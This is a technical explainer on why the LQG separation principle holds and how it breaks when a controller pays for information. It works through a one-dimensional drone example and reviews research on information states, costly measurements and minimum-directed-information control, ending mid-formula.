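# Why the separation of estimation and control fails in LQG problems when inference is a choice, and what replaces it

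## What does LQG control do, and what does the separation principle say?

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is a method for keeping a system near a target despite random disturbances, when the controller has only noisy measurements of the system. It assumes that the system responds linearly to the controller's actions, that the penalty on errors and effort is quadratic, and that the noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the best possible controller has an exact and fairly simple form. It combines an estimator, which uses the measurements to work out where the system probably is, with a regulator, which turns that estimate into an action. An engineer can design each part without considering the other, and the pair is still optimal. This result is called the separation principle.

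A drone holding its position in the wind is a typical case. Gusts push it out of place, a sensor measures its position with some error, and every correction by the propellers drains the battery. The controller must decide how much weight to give each reading and how strongly to correct. *Principles of frugal inference and control* (Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2024) uses such a drone, with two propellers, as a test case. Six numbers describe its state: two coordinates, a tilt angle and the velocity of each. If a drone can move only along a line, a single number describes its state, and this simpler case illustrates nearly all of the theory.

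### The system and its cost

Let s(t) be the state at step t (here the displacement from the hover point), a(t) the action and o(t) the observation. The system obeys two equations:

s(t+1) = D s(t) + E a(t) + w(t)

o(t) = s(t) + v(t)

D describes how much of a displacement carries over to the next step if nobody acts. The displacement dies away if D is below 1, stays if D equals 1, and grows if D is above 1, like the tilt of a falling pole. E is the strength of the actuator. The disturbance w has variance Q and the sensor error v has variance R. Both average zero, and neither depends on the other or on its own earlier values. When the state consists of several numbers, D, E, Q and R become matrices and the theory keeps its form.

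The cost of each step is C_s s² + C_a a², where C_s is the weight on displacement and C_a is the weight on effort. Doubling the displacement quadruples its cost, so the controller can tolerate small errors but must avoid large ones. It aims to minimize the long-run average cost per step, using only the observations received so far.

The running example uses D = E = 1, Q = 1, R = 2, C_s = 1 and C_a = 6. Without control, the drone stays where the last gust left it, and each new gust adds 1 to the variance of its position, so after a hundred steps it is typically about ten units from its post. The sensor is fairly poor, with a typical error of 1.4 units compared with 1 unit for a gust, and control effort is heavily penalized.

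### Estimating the state: the Kalman filter

The controller cannot observe the hidden state s directly, so it uses a belief, which is a probability distribution over s. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the exact belief is Gaussian and is fully described by two numbers. Its mean ŝ serves as the estimate, and its variance Σ measures how wrong that estimate tends to be. The Kalman filter computes both recursively.

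Every step has two halves. First the filter predicts. It moves the old estimate forward to D ŝ + E a, and the variance changes to

M = D² Σ + Q

because the old error carries over and the new disturbance adds to it. Then the observation arrives, and the filter compares it with the prediction. The difference is the prediction error, which the literature also calls the innovation. The filter corrects the estimate by a fraction K of it:

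new estimate = prediction + K × prediction error, with K = M / (M + R)

The filter gain K depends on how uncertain the prediction is relative to the sensor. If the sensor is perfect (R = 0), then K = 1 and the corrected estimate equals the reading. K is close to 0 when the sensor is very noisy, so the reading hardly changes the estimate. The correction reduces the variance from M to Σ = (1 − K) M.

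Chaining the two halves together produces an equation for M alone. Over many steps M settles at a constant value, which solves

M = D² M + Q − D² M² / (M + R)

This is the filter's Riccati equation. The first term is the uncertainty that would carry over if no observation came, the second is the uncertainty each new disturbance adds, and the last is the uncertainty an observation removes. The equation contains no measured values, so an engineer can calculate how accurate the filter will be before the drone takes off.

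In the running example, the equation reduces to M² = M + 2, which gives M = 2. The filter gain is therefore 2/4 = 1/2, and the error variance after each observation is 1. If the filter predicts a displacement of 2 and the sensor reads 4, the prediction error is 2. The filter adds half of that error to its prediction, so the new estimate is 3.

### Choosing the action: the linear-quadratic regulator

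Suppose the controller could see the state exactly. The best control law for this easier problem is the linear-quadratic regulator, a = L s, which multiplies the state s by the control gain L.

To find L, let P s² be the extra cost, from now on, of starting at displacement s instead of on target. An action a costs C_a a² at once and leaves the drone at D s + E a, apart from the next gust, which adds the same expected cost whatever the controller does. The best action minimises C_a a² + P (D s + E a)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

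L = − D E P / (C_a + E² P)

Putting this action back into the cost gives the value of P one step earlier. Working backwards in this way from a distant end point, P also settles at a constant:

P = C_s + D² P − (D E P)² / (C_a + E² P)

Here C_s is the penalty for being displaced now, D² P is the future penalty if the controller does nothing now, and the subtracted term is how much acting reduces the total. For the example, the equation reduces to P² = P + 6, so P = 3 and L = −3/9 = −1/3. The controller therefore removes a third of the displacement at every step. Adding up the penalties directly also gives 3. A drone one unit off target incurs 1 for the displacement and 6 × 1/9 for the push, and each later step adds 4/9 of the previous step's penalty. With a smaller penalty on effort, the controller would correct faster, and with no penalty it would cancel the whole displacement at once.

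The two Riccati equations have the same form. The filter's equation becomes the regulator's if we replace the disturbance variance Q with the state weight C_s, the sensor variance R with the effort weight C_a, and the sensor's sensitivity (1 here) with E. Rudolf Kalman called this correspondence duality. The filter's equation runs forward in time as evidence comes in, while the regulator's runs backward from future costs.

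### Joining the two

The real controller has only the estimate ŝ, not the state s. According to the separation principle, it should compute ŝ with the Kalman filter as if there were no control problem, compute L with the regulator's equation as if there were no sensor noise, and then act by a = L ŝ. Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), a set of lecture notes, derives this in discrete time and shows that the control gain does not depend on Q or R, and that the filter gain does not depend on C_s, C_a or the actuator strength E. Only D affects both gains. The result depends on a lemma in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming Lecture 6* (2015), that past actions do not affect the estimation error.

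With these two gains, an estimate of 3 leads to an action of −1 and a prediction of 2 for the next step. At each step, the estimate shrinks to two thirds of its value and then moves by half the prediction error. That error has variance M + R = 4, so half of it has variance 1. The variance of the estimate therefore settles at 1.8, the value that equals 4/9 of itself plus 1. The true state is the estimate plus an independent error of variance 1, so the state variance is 2.8. The action is a third of the estimate in size and has variance 0.2. The average cost per step is 2.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.0.

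The general formula in the Stanford notes gives the same figure, C_s Σ + P (M − Σ) = 1 + 3 × 1 = 4. The notes also split the cost into the cost when the controller observes the state exactly and the extra cost when it has to estimate the state. Here the first part is P Q = 3 and the second is 1.

Changing one number at a time shows the independence of the two designs. These are direct calculations from the equations above.

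| Version of the example | Filter gain K | Error variance Σ | Control gain L | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As set up | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 4.00 |
| Worse sensor (R = 6) | 0.33 | 2.00 | −0.33 | 5.00 |
| Stronger gusts (Q = 4) | 0.73 | 1.46 | −0.33 | 13.46 |
| Cheaper effort (C_a = 2) | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 3.00 |

In the second row, the sensor is much less reliable, but the controller responds to its estimate just as strongly, with a gain of −1/3. Only the filter changes, so that each reading now moves the estimate by a third of the prediction error instead of a half. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, makes a similar check on a system whose state is fully visible. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the gain stays the same while the expected cost rises with the variance.

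### Separation and certainty equivalence

The rule a = L ŝ has two properties that papers do not always distinguish, separation and certainty equivalence. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) defines separation as holding when some optimal controller uses its information only through the mean of its belief. Certainty equivalence is narrower, because it also requires the controller to treat the estimate as if it were the true state, applying the same gain to ŝ that it would apply to s.

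A controller can have the first property without the second. Suppose the drone hovers beside a wall, and the cost rises much faster than quadratically toward the wall. The Kalman filter works as before, and its error variance has settled at a known constant, so the best action still depends on the observations only through ŝ. But a drone with a bad sensor should now stay farther from the wall than a drone with a good one. The control law therefore can't be designed without knowing the size of the estimation error, although the filter can still be designed without knowing the costs. In LQG control, certainty equivalence makes the control law's design independent of the noise as well.

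Derpich and Yüksel note that in discrete time, with a linear system and quadratic cost, separation also holds when the noise is not Gaussian. But the estimator, which is the mean of the belief, is then no longer a linear function of the observations and may be very hard to compute. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the usual fallback is to run the Kalman filter anyway, which gives the best controller among those that are linear in the data.

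Certainty equivalence is often loosely defined as replacing every random quantity by its average and solving the resulting problem. In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) pointed out that the result can depend on how the equations are written. Their example has a random coefficient that multiplies the state. Suppose the coefficient is 1 or 9 with equal probability, so its average is 5. If it is instead written as the square of a quantity that is 1 or 3, replacing that quantity by its average of 2 gives a coefficient of 4, and therefore a different control law for the same system. To avoid this, van de Water and Willems define certainty equivalence in terms of the control action. At each step, the designer finds the action that would be best if the whole course of the noise were known in advance, then averages that action over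 the uncertainty that remains given the observations. They prove that the LQG problem has the certainty equivalence property in this sense, in both discrete and continuous time.

### Where the results came from

The idea began in economics, with the question of how a planner should act when future demand or prices are uncertain. Herbert Simon published a version in 1956. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) compared a planner who takes all the uncertainty into account with one who sets every uncertain quantity to its mean, and found that under certain conditions both take the same first action. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit Simon with the term and Theil with a similar result from 1954.

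Economists still use the property to solve problems in two steps. They find the best plan as if the future were known, then replace the unknown values with forecasts. As QuantEcon explains, the first step depends only on preferences and technology and the second only on the random environment, so an analyst studying a change in the environment only has to redo the forecasts. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent found a similar division even for a decision maker who distrusts the model and wants a rule that still works if the model is wrong. The distrust changes the forecasting step but not the planning step.

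In engineering, Kalman published his filter in 1960, and a year later Joseph and Tou extended the linear-quadratic theory to noisy observations. In 1968, Murray Wonham proved a separation theorem in continuous time for control laws that act on the state estimate and for costs more general than quadratic. His proof is difficult to follow, and Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) note in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* that, among other restrictions, it requires as many measured quantities as state variables.

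Georgiou and Lindquist also found that many early authors assumed without proof that the error variance does not depend on the control law. In continuous time this needs a proof, because a nonlinear control law makes the signals in the loop non-Gaussian, and the proof must rule out that such a law extracts more information from the data than a linear one could. They add that the difficulty does not arise in the usual discrete-time problem, where an action can affect only later observations. The running example is a problem of this kind.

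### Counting what the controller knows

The error variance used so far measures how accurate the estimate is. A second measure, mutual information, gives the controller's information in bits. The mutual information between two random quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It equals the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of the pair, where entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the two quantities are independent.

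For two Gaussian quantities the definition collapses into a short formula. A Gaussian variable with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πe σ²), and a similar expression holds for a pair. As Krafft (2013), in *Correlation and Mutual Information*, shows, nearly everything cancels in the subtraction and only the correlation ρ between the two remains:

mutual information = − ½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits

Krafft uses natural logarithms, while base 2 gives bits. For the state and its Kalman estimate, 1 − ρ² is the error variance divided by the state variance, so the formula becomes ½ log₂(state variance / error variance). One bit halves the uncertainty about the state, measured as a standard deviation.

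In the running example the ratio is 2.8 to 1, so the mutual information between the state and the belief is ½ log₂ 2.8 = 0.743 bit. This is the total information the belief holds about the present state. Someone who knew only how this controlled drone usually behaves would guess its position with a typical error of 1.67 units. The controller's filter reduces that error to 1 unit.

The cost function in the standard LQG problem penalizes displacement and effort but not those 0.743 bits, and the filter is always as accurate as the data allow. On real machines, however, computation uses limited resources. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues mention planetary rovers, whose radiation-hardened processors are slow, and brain implants with strict limits on energy and heat. They therefore add a third term to the cost, a penalty of C_b for every bit of total information. With a penalty of 1 per bit, the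 cost of the controller worked out above would rise from 4 to 4.743 per step. It is then no longer obvious that the controller should keep the best filter available, or that the regulator designed for a filter with no penalty is still the right one, so the separation of estimation and control may no longer hold.

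## Why does separation need a belief that carries the whole past?

After an hour of flight, the drone's LQG controller has received thousands of readings and taken thousands of actions, but it chooses its next action from a single number, the latest estimate. This works because the exact belief keeps all the information from past readings and actions that is relevant to the state. A simpler filter would lose some of that information, and a step in the proof of separation would then fail.

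### The belief as a state

Suppose the controller holds the belief b(s), takes the action a and then receives the observation o. Bayes' rule gives the new belief, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

new b(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) × ∫ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) ds

The integral moves the old belief forward through the dynamics, and the factor in front weights each possible new state by how likely it makes the observation. Older observations and actions do not appear in the update. They also do not help predict the next observation, because b and a determine its probabilities. Given the exact belief and the next action, the history therefore adds nothing to predictions of the next cost, observation or belief. This makes the belief a sufficient statistic, and it has the Markov property because predicting its future requires only its present value and the actions taken from now on.

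The controller always has access to its own belief, so a problem with a hidden state becomes one with a visible state if the belief is treated as the state. This reduction goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). In the same year, Striebel defined sufficient statistics for optimal control. Yuškevič's *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information* (1976) extended the reduction to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

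Dynamic programming, the backward method that produced the regulator's equation, now applies to beliefs. Let V(b, t) be the lowest expected cost from step t onward for a controller whose belief is b. Then

V(b, t) = minimum over a of [expected cost of this step + expected V(next belief, t+1)]

and the designer solves this from the last step back to the first.

Separation does not always need the full posterior. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) set out two conditions that a summary of the history must meet. It must be as good as the whole history for predicting both the cost of the present step and the summary's own next value. They call such a summary an information state, an idea they trace through several earlier authors, including Witsenhausen in 1976. They prove by backward induction that the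 value computed from the summary equals the value computed from the history. Both values are zero at the end of the problem, and if they are equal at step t+1, the two conditions make them equal at step t.

One example is a machine whose wear is hidden until someone pays to inspect it. An information state here is the condition found at the last inspection and the time since then, which is much simpler than a probability for every possible condition. So a summary can leave out information about the past that affects neither costs nor how the summary itself evolves.

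For most problems the belief is still hard to work with. With a finite number of hidden states, it is a list of probabilities that varies continuously. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed that the best achievable payoff is then a convex function of those probabilities made of flat pieces, and gave an algorithm that uses this shape. The general problem is still PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, note that even finding an approximately optimal policy is PSPACE-hard.

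LQG control avoids this because the variance of its belief has settled to a constant, so the estimate ŝ alone is an information state. In the drone example, the estimate changes at each step by the action plus a random shock, and the estimation error adds a constant amount to the expected state cost. The problem is therefore equivalent to a fully observed one with ŝ as the displacement, and the regulator's equation applies unchanged.

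### The proof of separation

A second route to the same result shows more clearly what each part of the argument needs. It begins with an algebraic identity, which comes from completing the square in a and using the regulator's equation for P:

C_s s² + C_a a² + P (D s + E a)² = P s² + (C_a + E² P)(a − L s)²

For the drone, this becomes s² + 6a² + 3(s + a)² = 3s² + 9(a + s/3)². The left side is the cost of this step plus the future cost from the state the action leads to. On the right, the action appears only in the last square, which measures how far it is from L s = −s/3, the action that a regulator would take if it could see the state.

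The next gust adds Q to the average of the squared next state. Rearranging the identity, the expected cost of step t is

P s(t)² − P s(t+1)² + P Q + (C_a + E² P)(a − L s)²

averaged over the noise. In a sum over many steps, the first two terms cancel from one step to the next and leave only the two ends. Provided the state variance stays bounded, the ends contribute nothing to the long-run average, so

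average cost = P Q + (C_a + E² P) × average of (a − L s)²

The derivation so far uses no property of the filter, and the formula holds for any stable controller. The first term is the loss due to the gusts, which even a controller that measured the state perfectly would incur. The second is the loss from departing from that controller's actions.

Now the belief comes in. Write the departure as

a − L s = (a − L ŝ) − L (s − ŝ)

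and average its square given everything the controller has observed and done. The first bracket is then a known number. The second contains the estimation error, whose average given the history is zero, because ŝ is the mean of the exact belief. The cross term therefore vanishes and leaves (a − L ŝ)² + L² Σ. The controller can make the first part zero by choosing a = L ŝ. What remains is

average cost = P Q + Θ Σ, with Θ = (C_a + E² P) L²

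When the state has several components, Θ is the matrix Lᵀ(C_a + Eᵀ P E)L and the last term becomes trace(Θ Σ), where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The weight Θ determines how much estimation errors add to the average cost, and it depends only on the regulator. In the running example Θ = 9 × 1/9 = 1, and the formula gives the average cost of 4 found earlier. If some combination of state components has no effect on the best action, L maps it to zero and errors in that combination add nothing to the cost.

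When the objective does not penalize information, the same filter is optimal for every Θ, because the mean of the exact belief minimizes the expected squared error in every direction at once. The designer can therefore choose the filter without knowing Θ. With a penalty on information, the designer needs Θ to decide which errors are worth reducing.

It remains to show that the actions cannot change Σ. Imagine a second drone that meets the same gusts and the same sensor errors but never acts. The real drone's position differs from the idle drone's only by the accumulated effect of past actions, and the controller can calculate that effect exactly. By subtracting it from each reading, the controller recovers the readings the idle drone would have produced. Both drones therefore supply the same information about the gusts, and the estimation error is the same in both. The recursion for the error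 shows this directly:

new error = (1 − K)(D × old error + w) − K v

Here w is the gust since the last step and v is the error of the new reading. The action cancels because it enters the true state and the predicted state in the same way. The regulator can therefore minimize the first part of the cost and the filter the second, without either affecting the other's part.

The proof assumes that the belief is Markov and that the controller cannot influence the error. Markov here means that ŝ is the mean of the state given the entire history, so no past observation can still predict the error.

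In LQG control, the error variance is the same for every history, so the controller cannot reduce it by choosing different actions. More generally, Bozkurt and colleagues note that in every partially observed problem, the posterior for a given history of observations and actions is the same whatever policy led to it. This property is weaker, because a policy may still steer toward histories that leave less uncertainty. If the drone's sensor worked better close to a beacon, flying there would shrink the error. Actions would then have what control theorists call a dual effect, on the state and on later uncertainty.

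### A filter with the wrong gain

The first premise can fail even when the second holds. Suppose the drone's filter has the correct model and predicts correctly, but corrects its predictions by a fraction k other than 1/2. The recursion for the error still contains no action, so the controller still cannot affect the error's variance. But the estimate is no longer the mean of the exact belief.

The prediction errors show this. When the filter is exact, each prediction already uses everything in the past, and the next prediction error is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. If it were not, someone could use the correlation to improve the prediction. With gain k, the covariance between one prediction error and the next is

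(1 − k) M − k R, where M = (1 + 2k²) / (2k − k²)

and M is again the error variance just before an observation. Dividing by M + R gives the correlation. It is zero at k = 1/2 and at no other gain between 0 and 1. The next table gives the result of a direct calculation for three filters, each combined first with the regulator's gain of −1/3 and then with the constant control gain that suits it best.

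| Filter gain k | Correlation of successive prediction errors | Error variance | Cost with L = −0.33 | Best control gain | Cost with best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.57 | 4.57 | −0.69 | 4.03 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | −0.33 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.22 | 1.27 | 4.27 | −0.25 | 4.04 |

At a gain of 0.25 the filter corrects too little. After a prediction error of 2 it adds 0.5 to the estimate, which leaves the estimate 0.625 too low on average, so the next reading exceeds its prediction by 0.625 on average. At a gain of 0.75 the filter corrects too much, and the next prediction error tends to have the opposite sign. Engineers can therefore test a running filter, using only its readings and predictions, by checking whether successive prediction errors tend to have the same sign or opposite signs.

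With the sluggish filter and the regulator's gain, past estimates contain information that the present one lacks. The present estimate, used unchanged, has an error variance of 1.571, compared with 1.000 for the exact filter. Most of the excess arises because the estimate is too close to zero, and multiplying it by 1.76 lowers the error variance to 1.030. Using the previous estimate as well lowers it to 1.008, and using all the estimates to date lowers it to 1.000. A controller that stored its old estimates could match the exact filter because it could calculate each prediction error from the resulting change in the estimate, reconstruct every reading, and run the correct filter on the readings.

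The proof fails here because the cross term no longer vanishes, although the formula with (a − L s)² still holds. When the estimate is positive, the true displacement is on average larger, so pushing harder than L ŝ reduces the expected departure from the ideal action. In the table, with the filter at 0.25, the cost is 4.57 with the regulator's gain and 4.03 when that gain is doubled to about −0.69. Certainty equivalence therefore fails, since the best response to the estimate is no longer the best response to a state of the same size.

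Rescaling the estimate once and then using the ordinary regulator would not restore the separation either, because the right scale depends on the control gain. The scale is 1.76 when the gain is −1/3 and 2.17 when it is −0.69. An estimate of 1 from the same filter therefore implies a different average displacement under each control law, so a designer cannot interpret the estimate before choosing how to act on it. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues say they set the LQG controller aside because the Markov property is lost. They follow the state and the action jointly and choose the filter and control gain together, as a frugal strategy.

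Outside the linear case, the summary a controller uses can also affect what kind of rule works best. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) surveys controllers that act on any summary they can update step by step. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the general hidden-state problem described above. If the summary is an information state, one fixed rule from summary to action is enough. Otherwise, a rule that changes over time or randomizes its actions may do better.

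Their first example is a row of cells, each with one right action and one wrong one. The right action earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, and many cells share a colour. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier, an agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions collects a total of 10, since it never errs, but by Sinha and Mahajan's formula the best fixed rule from colour to action collects only about 4. In their second example the agent observes nothing, and the best fixed rule is to choose between two actions at random, giving one of them a probability of about 0.39.

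Sinha and Mahajan explain both effects by comparing the problem with decentralized control, in which several controllers work toward one goal without sharing all their information. A controller that forgets is similar because its later decisions cannot draw on all the information available for its earlier ones. Standard dynamic programming assumes that nothing is forgotten, so the summary such a controller keeps cannot simply serve as the state.

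### Beliefs that are nearly Markov

A small violation ought to do only a little harm, and Subramanian and colleagues turned that intuition into a theorem. They relax their two conditions. A summary is an approximate information state if it predicts the cost of a step to within ε, and if the distribution it predicts for its own next value lies within a distance δ of the true one. Both limits must hold for every possible history. The designer then does dynamic programming on the summary as if it were exact. The loss compared with the best history-based policy is at most 2α, where α adds up backward through time:

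α(t) = ε(t) + ρ(t+1) δ(t) + α(t+1)

The factor ρ converts an error in the predicted distribution into an error in cost, and it is large when the future cost varies sharply from one summary to another. The 2 appears because the proof compares the approximate value with both the best achievable value and the value the resulting policy achieves, and each comparison has an error of at most α. For a problem that never ends, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, Sinha and Mahajan give the bound as 2(ε + γδρ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this multiplies ε, the error in the predicted cost, by 20.

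The theorem is useful because an agent can estimate both errors from data and train its summary to reduce them. However, *Discrete Approximate Information States in Partially Observable Environments* (Yang, 2023) observed that it was unclear whether the bounds are tight or give good performance in practice. For the drone with the filter at 0.25, some rare histories put the exact estimate arbitrarily far from the filter's estimate. Because the cost is quadratic, no finite ε covers all of these histories, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though a suitable control gain keeps the real loss below one percent.

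Later work has tightened the general bound. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, use an inequality that accounts for the overlap between two nearby distributions. Solving their recursion, with r the largest reward, limits the gap between the approximate and the true value to

[ε + γδr/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ + γδ/2)

and the improvement is the term γδ/2 in the denominator. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, the limit falls from 9.0 to 6.2, on a scale where the greatest possible total is 10. With δ = 0.01 it falls only from 0.90 to 0.86. The refinement helps most where the guarantee was already weak.

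Anjarlekar and colleagues get stronger results for one common kind of summary, a window of the most recent actions and observations. They assume that each new observation brings any two beliefs closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The effect of everything before the window and the error in value then both shrink exponentially with the window's length. Similarly, the error recursion in the drone's exact filter halves an old error at every step, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten steps. Kim (2026), in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, found that for LQG systems in general, the mismatch between the exact belief and one based on a truncated history also decays roughly exponentially with memory length. However, Kim holds the policy fixed and measures the error in its estimated cost under the truncated belief, not the loss of a controller designed around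 a short memory.

This kind of forgetting is not guaranteed. Anjarlekar and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which a sign at the entrance shows the agent which way to turn at the far end of a corridor. Nothing in the corridor repeats the message, so once the sign drops out of the window, the agent can only guess, and the value of its position is about half what it would be with full memory. A longer window helps only if it reaches back to the sign.

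Other bounds measure the shortfall in terms closer to a price per bit. *MaxIM*, a 2026 paper on agents that keep a running summary of what they have observed, limits the expected loss of value by

√2 × r/(1 − γ)² × √I

where I is the information about the relevant hidden quantity that the history contains and the summary lacks. *MaxIM* (2026) thereby ties performance directly to discarded information, but the square root makes the limit loose when little is missing. The drone's filter at 0.25, with the regulator's gain, lacks only ½ log₂(1.030/1.000), or about 0.02 bit. In a problem with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a gap of that size would give a limit of about 17, when no two policies can differ by more than 20.

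All of these are upper bounds, so they cannot show that a given amount of memory is too little. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) treats a controller's B bits of memory as a lossy compression of the history and derives a lower bound on the loss of any such controller. It also gives a design whose distance from the optimum is bounded.

Two results also address what happens when the control law stays the same and only the estimator gets worse. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) bounds the loss when a policy designed for an approximate model uses any belief computed from the observations. The bound grows with the error in the model and with the distance between that belief and the exact one. Bozkurt and colleagues go further and allow any estimate, which the controller treats as the true state. For bounded costs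 and smooth dynamics, their bound on the loss depends on the largest expected estimation error over all histories.

That quantity is simple to interpret, but it measures only the size of the error, not whether the error is avoidable. The drone's Kalman filter has a typical error of 1 unit, yet a controller that treats its estimate as the true state performs as well as the best possible controller. Bozkurt and colleagues also identify a case in which such a policy is a poor choice whatever the estimator. If the agent can accept a penalty to take a measurement that reveals the state, a controller that treats its estimate as certain will never take the measurement, even when the penalty is small.

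## When does separation survive a choice about how well to observe?

The rule a = L ŝ doesn't determine whether a measurement is worth making, but in LQG control this is easy to fix. The designer can decide how well the agent should observe as a separate problem, often before the system starts running, and keep the same control law. The only difference is that the designer now needs to solve the regulator's equation before choosing the sensors.

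### Paying for each reading

Suppose every position reading costs the drone a fixed amount c, and the drone may skip readings. At a step without a reading, the error variance grows by Q = 1. Since neither the values of the readings nor the drone's actions affect this variance, the schedule alone determines it at every future step. The cost formula from the proof of separation therefore still applies, with Σ averaged over the schedule:

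average cost = P Q + Θ × average of Σ + c × share of steps with a reading

Here Θ = 1 and P Q = 3. Solving the filter's equation for three regular schedules gives these costs.

| Schedule | Average error variance | Control gain L | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.00 | −0.33 | 4.00 + c |
| Every second step | 1.74 | −0.33 | 4.74 + c/2 |
| Every third step | 2.37 | −0.33 | 5.37 + c/3 |

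Reading every second step has a lower total cost than reading every step once the cost per reading exceeds 1.47, and reading every third step has a lower total cost than reading every second once it exceeds 3.82. The control gain is the same for all three schedules.

The drone gains nothing by revising its measurement schedule in flight. A schedule that depends on past readings is a random choice among fixed schedules. Its expected cost is an average of theirs, so it cannot be lower than that of the best fixed schedule. This argument assumes that the drone must decide whether to take a reading before it knows the result.

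The control costs determine Θ and so help determine how many readings are worth taking, but neither the price c nor the sensor noise enters the regulator's equation. In a one-dimensional system, that equation gives Θ = C_s + (D² − 1) P. The running example has D = 1, so Θ equals C_s, the weight on displacement. Doubling that weight doubles the value of a reading and raises the first of the two thresholds from 1.47 to 2.94. The weight on effort does not affect Θ here, but it would if D were not 1.

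This problem came up early in the space programme. Peschon, Dressler and colleagues (1966), in *Research on the Design of Adaptive Control Systems*, a report for NASA, introduced "measurement adaptive systems", in which the measuring equipment rather than the controller adapts to circumstances, and treated information as another resource to manage. Meier, Peschon and Dressler (1967), in *Optimal control of measurement subsystems*, formulated the general problem of controlling a plant and its measurements together, and solved the measurement scheduling problem for linear systems with quadratic costs. Athans (1971), in *Optimal Measurement Strategies for Linear Stochastic Systems*, let the designer pick one of many sensors at each moment, each with its own measurement cost. He turned the choice into a deterministic control problem, since the sensor schedule alone determines the error variance.

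*Optimal control of stochastic systems with costly observations* (2005) starts from the general hidden-state problem, in which both actions and observations can alter later uncertainty, and then specializes to LQG control, where the separation principle still holds. An estimator with a query strategy replaces the ordinary Kalman filter, and a dynamic programming equation determines which observation to request and when.

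### Choosing among many sensors

With several components to estimate and several sensors available, Θ becomes a matrix and affects which sensors to choose as well as how many. Tzoumas, Carlone and colleagues (2018), in *LQG Control and Sensing Co-design*, studied a system with a finite set of sensors, each of which uses some amount of a resource such as power. The designer switches on a subset for the whole run, either to get the best control within a limit on total resource use or to reach a required level of control with the least use. They prove that the designer can reach an optimal design in sequence, first running the regulator's equation backward to get L and Θ, then finding the subset with the smallest sum of trace(Θ Σ) over time, and finally running the Kalman filter on the chosen sensors and applying L to its estimate.

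Ordinary sensor selection for accurate estimates minimizes trace(Σ), which weights errors in all components equally. Trace(Θ Σ) instead counts only errors that affect the actions, so a sensor that measures only a combination that L maps to zero has no direct value, however accurate it is.

The second step is hard to compute. With 30 sensors there are about a billion subsets, and Tzoumas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the optimum on every problem, even when all sensors cost the same. They therefore use a greedy algorithm that keeps adding the sensor with the largest reduction in weighted error per unit of cost, and compare the result with the best single sensor. The guarantee depends on a number γ between 0 and 1, which measures how close the problem comes to diminishing returns, where each sensor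 helps less the more sensors are already on. If the greedy choice uses the whole budget, it achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the greatest possible improvement over having no sensors, or 63 percent for γ = 1 and 39 percent for γ = 0.5.

The algorithm did much better than this when Tzoumas and colleagues simulated robots flying in formation and a robot navigating with limited resources. In every case small enough to check by brute force, its control cost matched the optimum. Sensors chosen to minimize the plain estimation error gave worse control, often about as bad as sensors picked at random. So a designer who picks the sensors before looking at the control costs can waste most of the budget.

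### Paying for new information

A choice among sensors is a choice among a few fixed levels of accuracy. An agent that limits its own processing can choose any level, and a natural price is then one per bit. The bits in question are those that each step adds to what the agent already knew. Before a reading, the error variance is M, and afterwards it is Σ, so the newly gained information is

½ log₂(M / Σ) bits

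For the drone's full Kalman filter, the newly gained information is ½ log₂(2/1) = 0.5 bit per step. The belief contains 0.743 bit in total, but part of that carries over from earlier steps and was already counted there. The sum of the newly gained information over time is the directed information, which measures the flow from one process to another and excludes the flow in the reverse direction. Here, the reverse flow is the influence of actions on later states.

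Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, asked how little information must flow from the state to the actions to keep the control cost below a given limit. In their main problem the state is fully visible, so any inaccuracy is the agent's choice. The optimal design has three steps.

The first is the regulator. The designer solves the regulator's equation for P and L, exactly as if information were free, and computes Θ.

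The second is the choice of a virtual sensor, which reports some combinations of the state components with added Gaussian noise. No such device has to exist. The virtual sensor can be a computation that deliberately blurs what the agent takes in. To find it, the designer first looks for the best error covariance Σ, using a helper matrix Π:

minimize ½ log₂ det(Π⁻¹) + ½ log₂ det(Q)

subject to

- trace(Θ Σ) + trace(P Q) ≤ the cost limit
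- DΣDᵀ + Q − Σ has no negative eigenvalue
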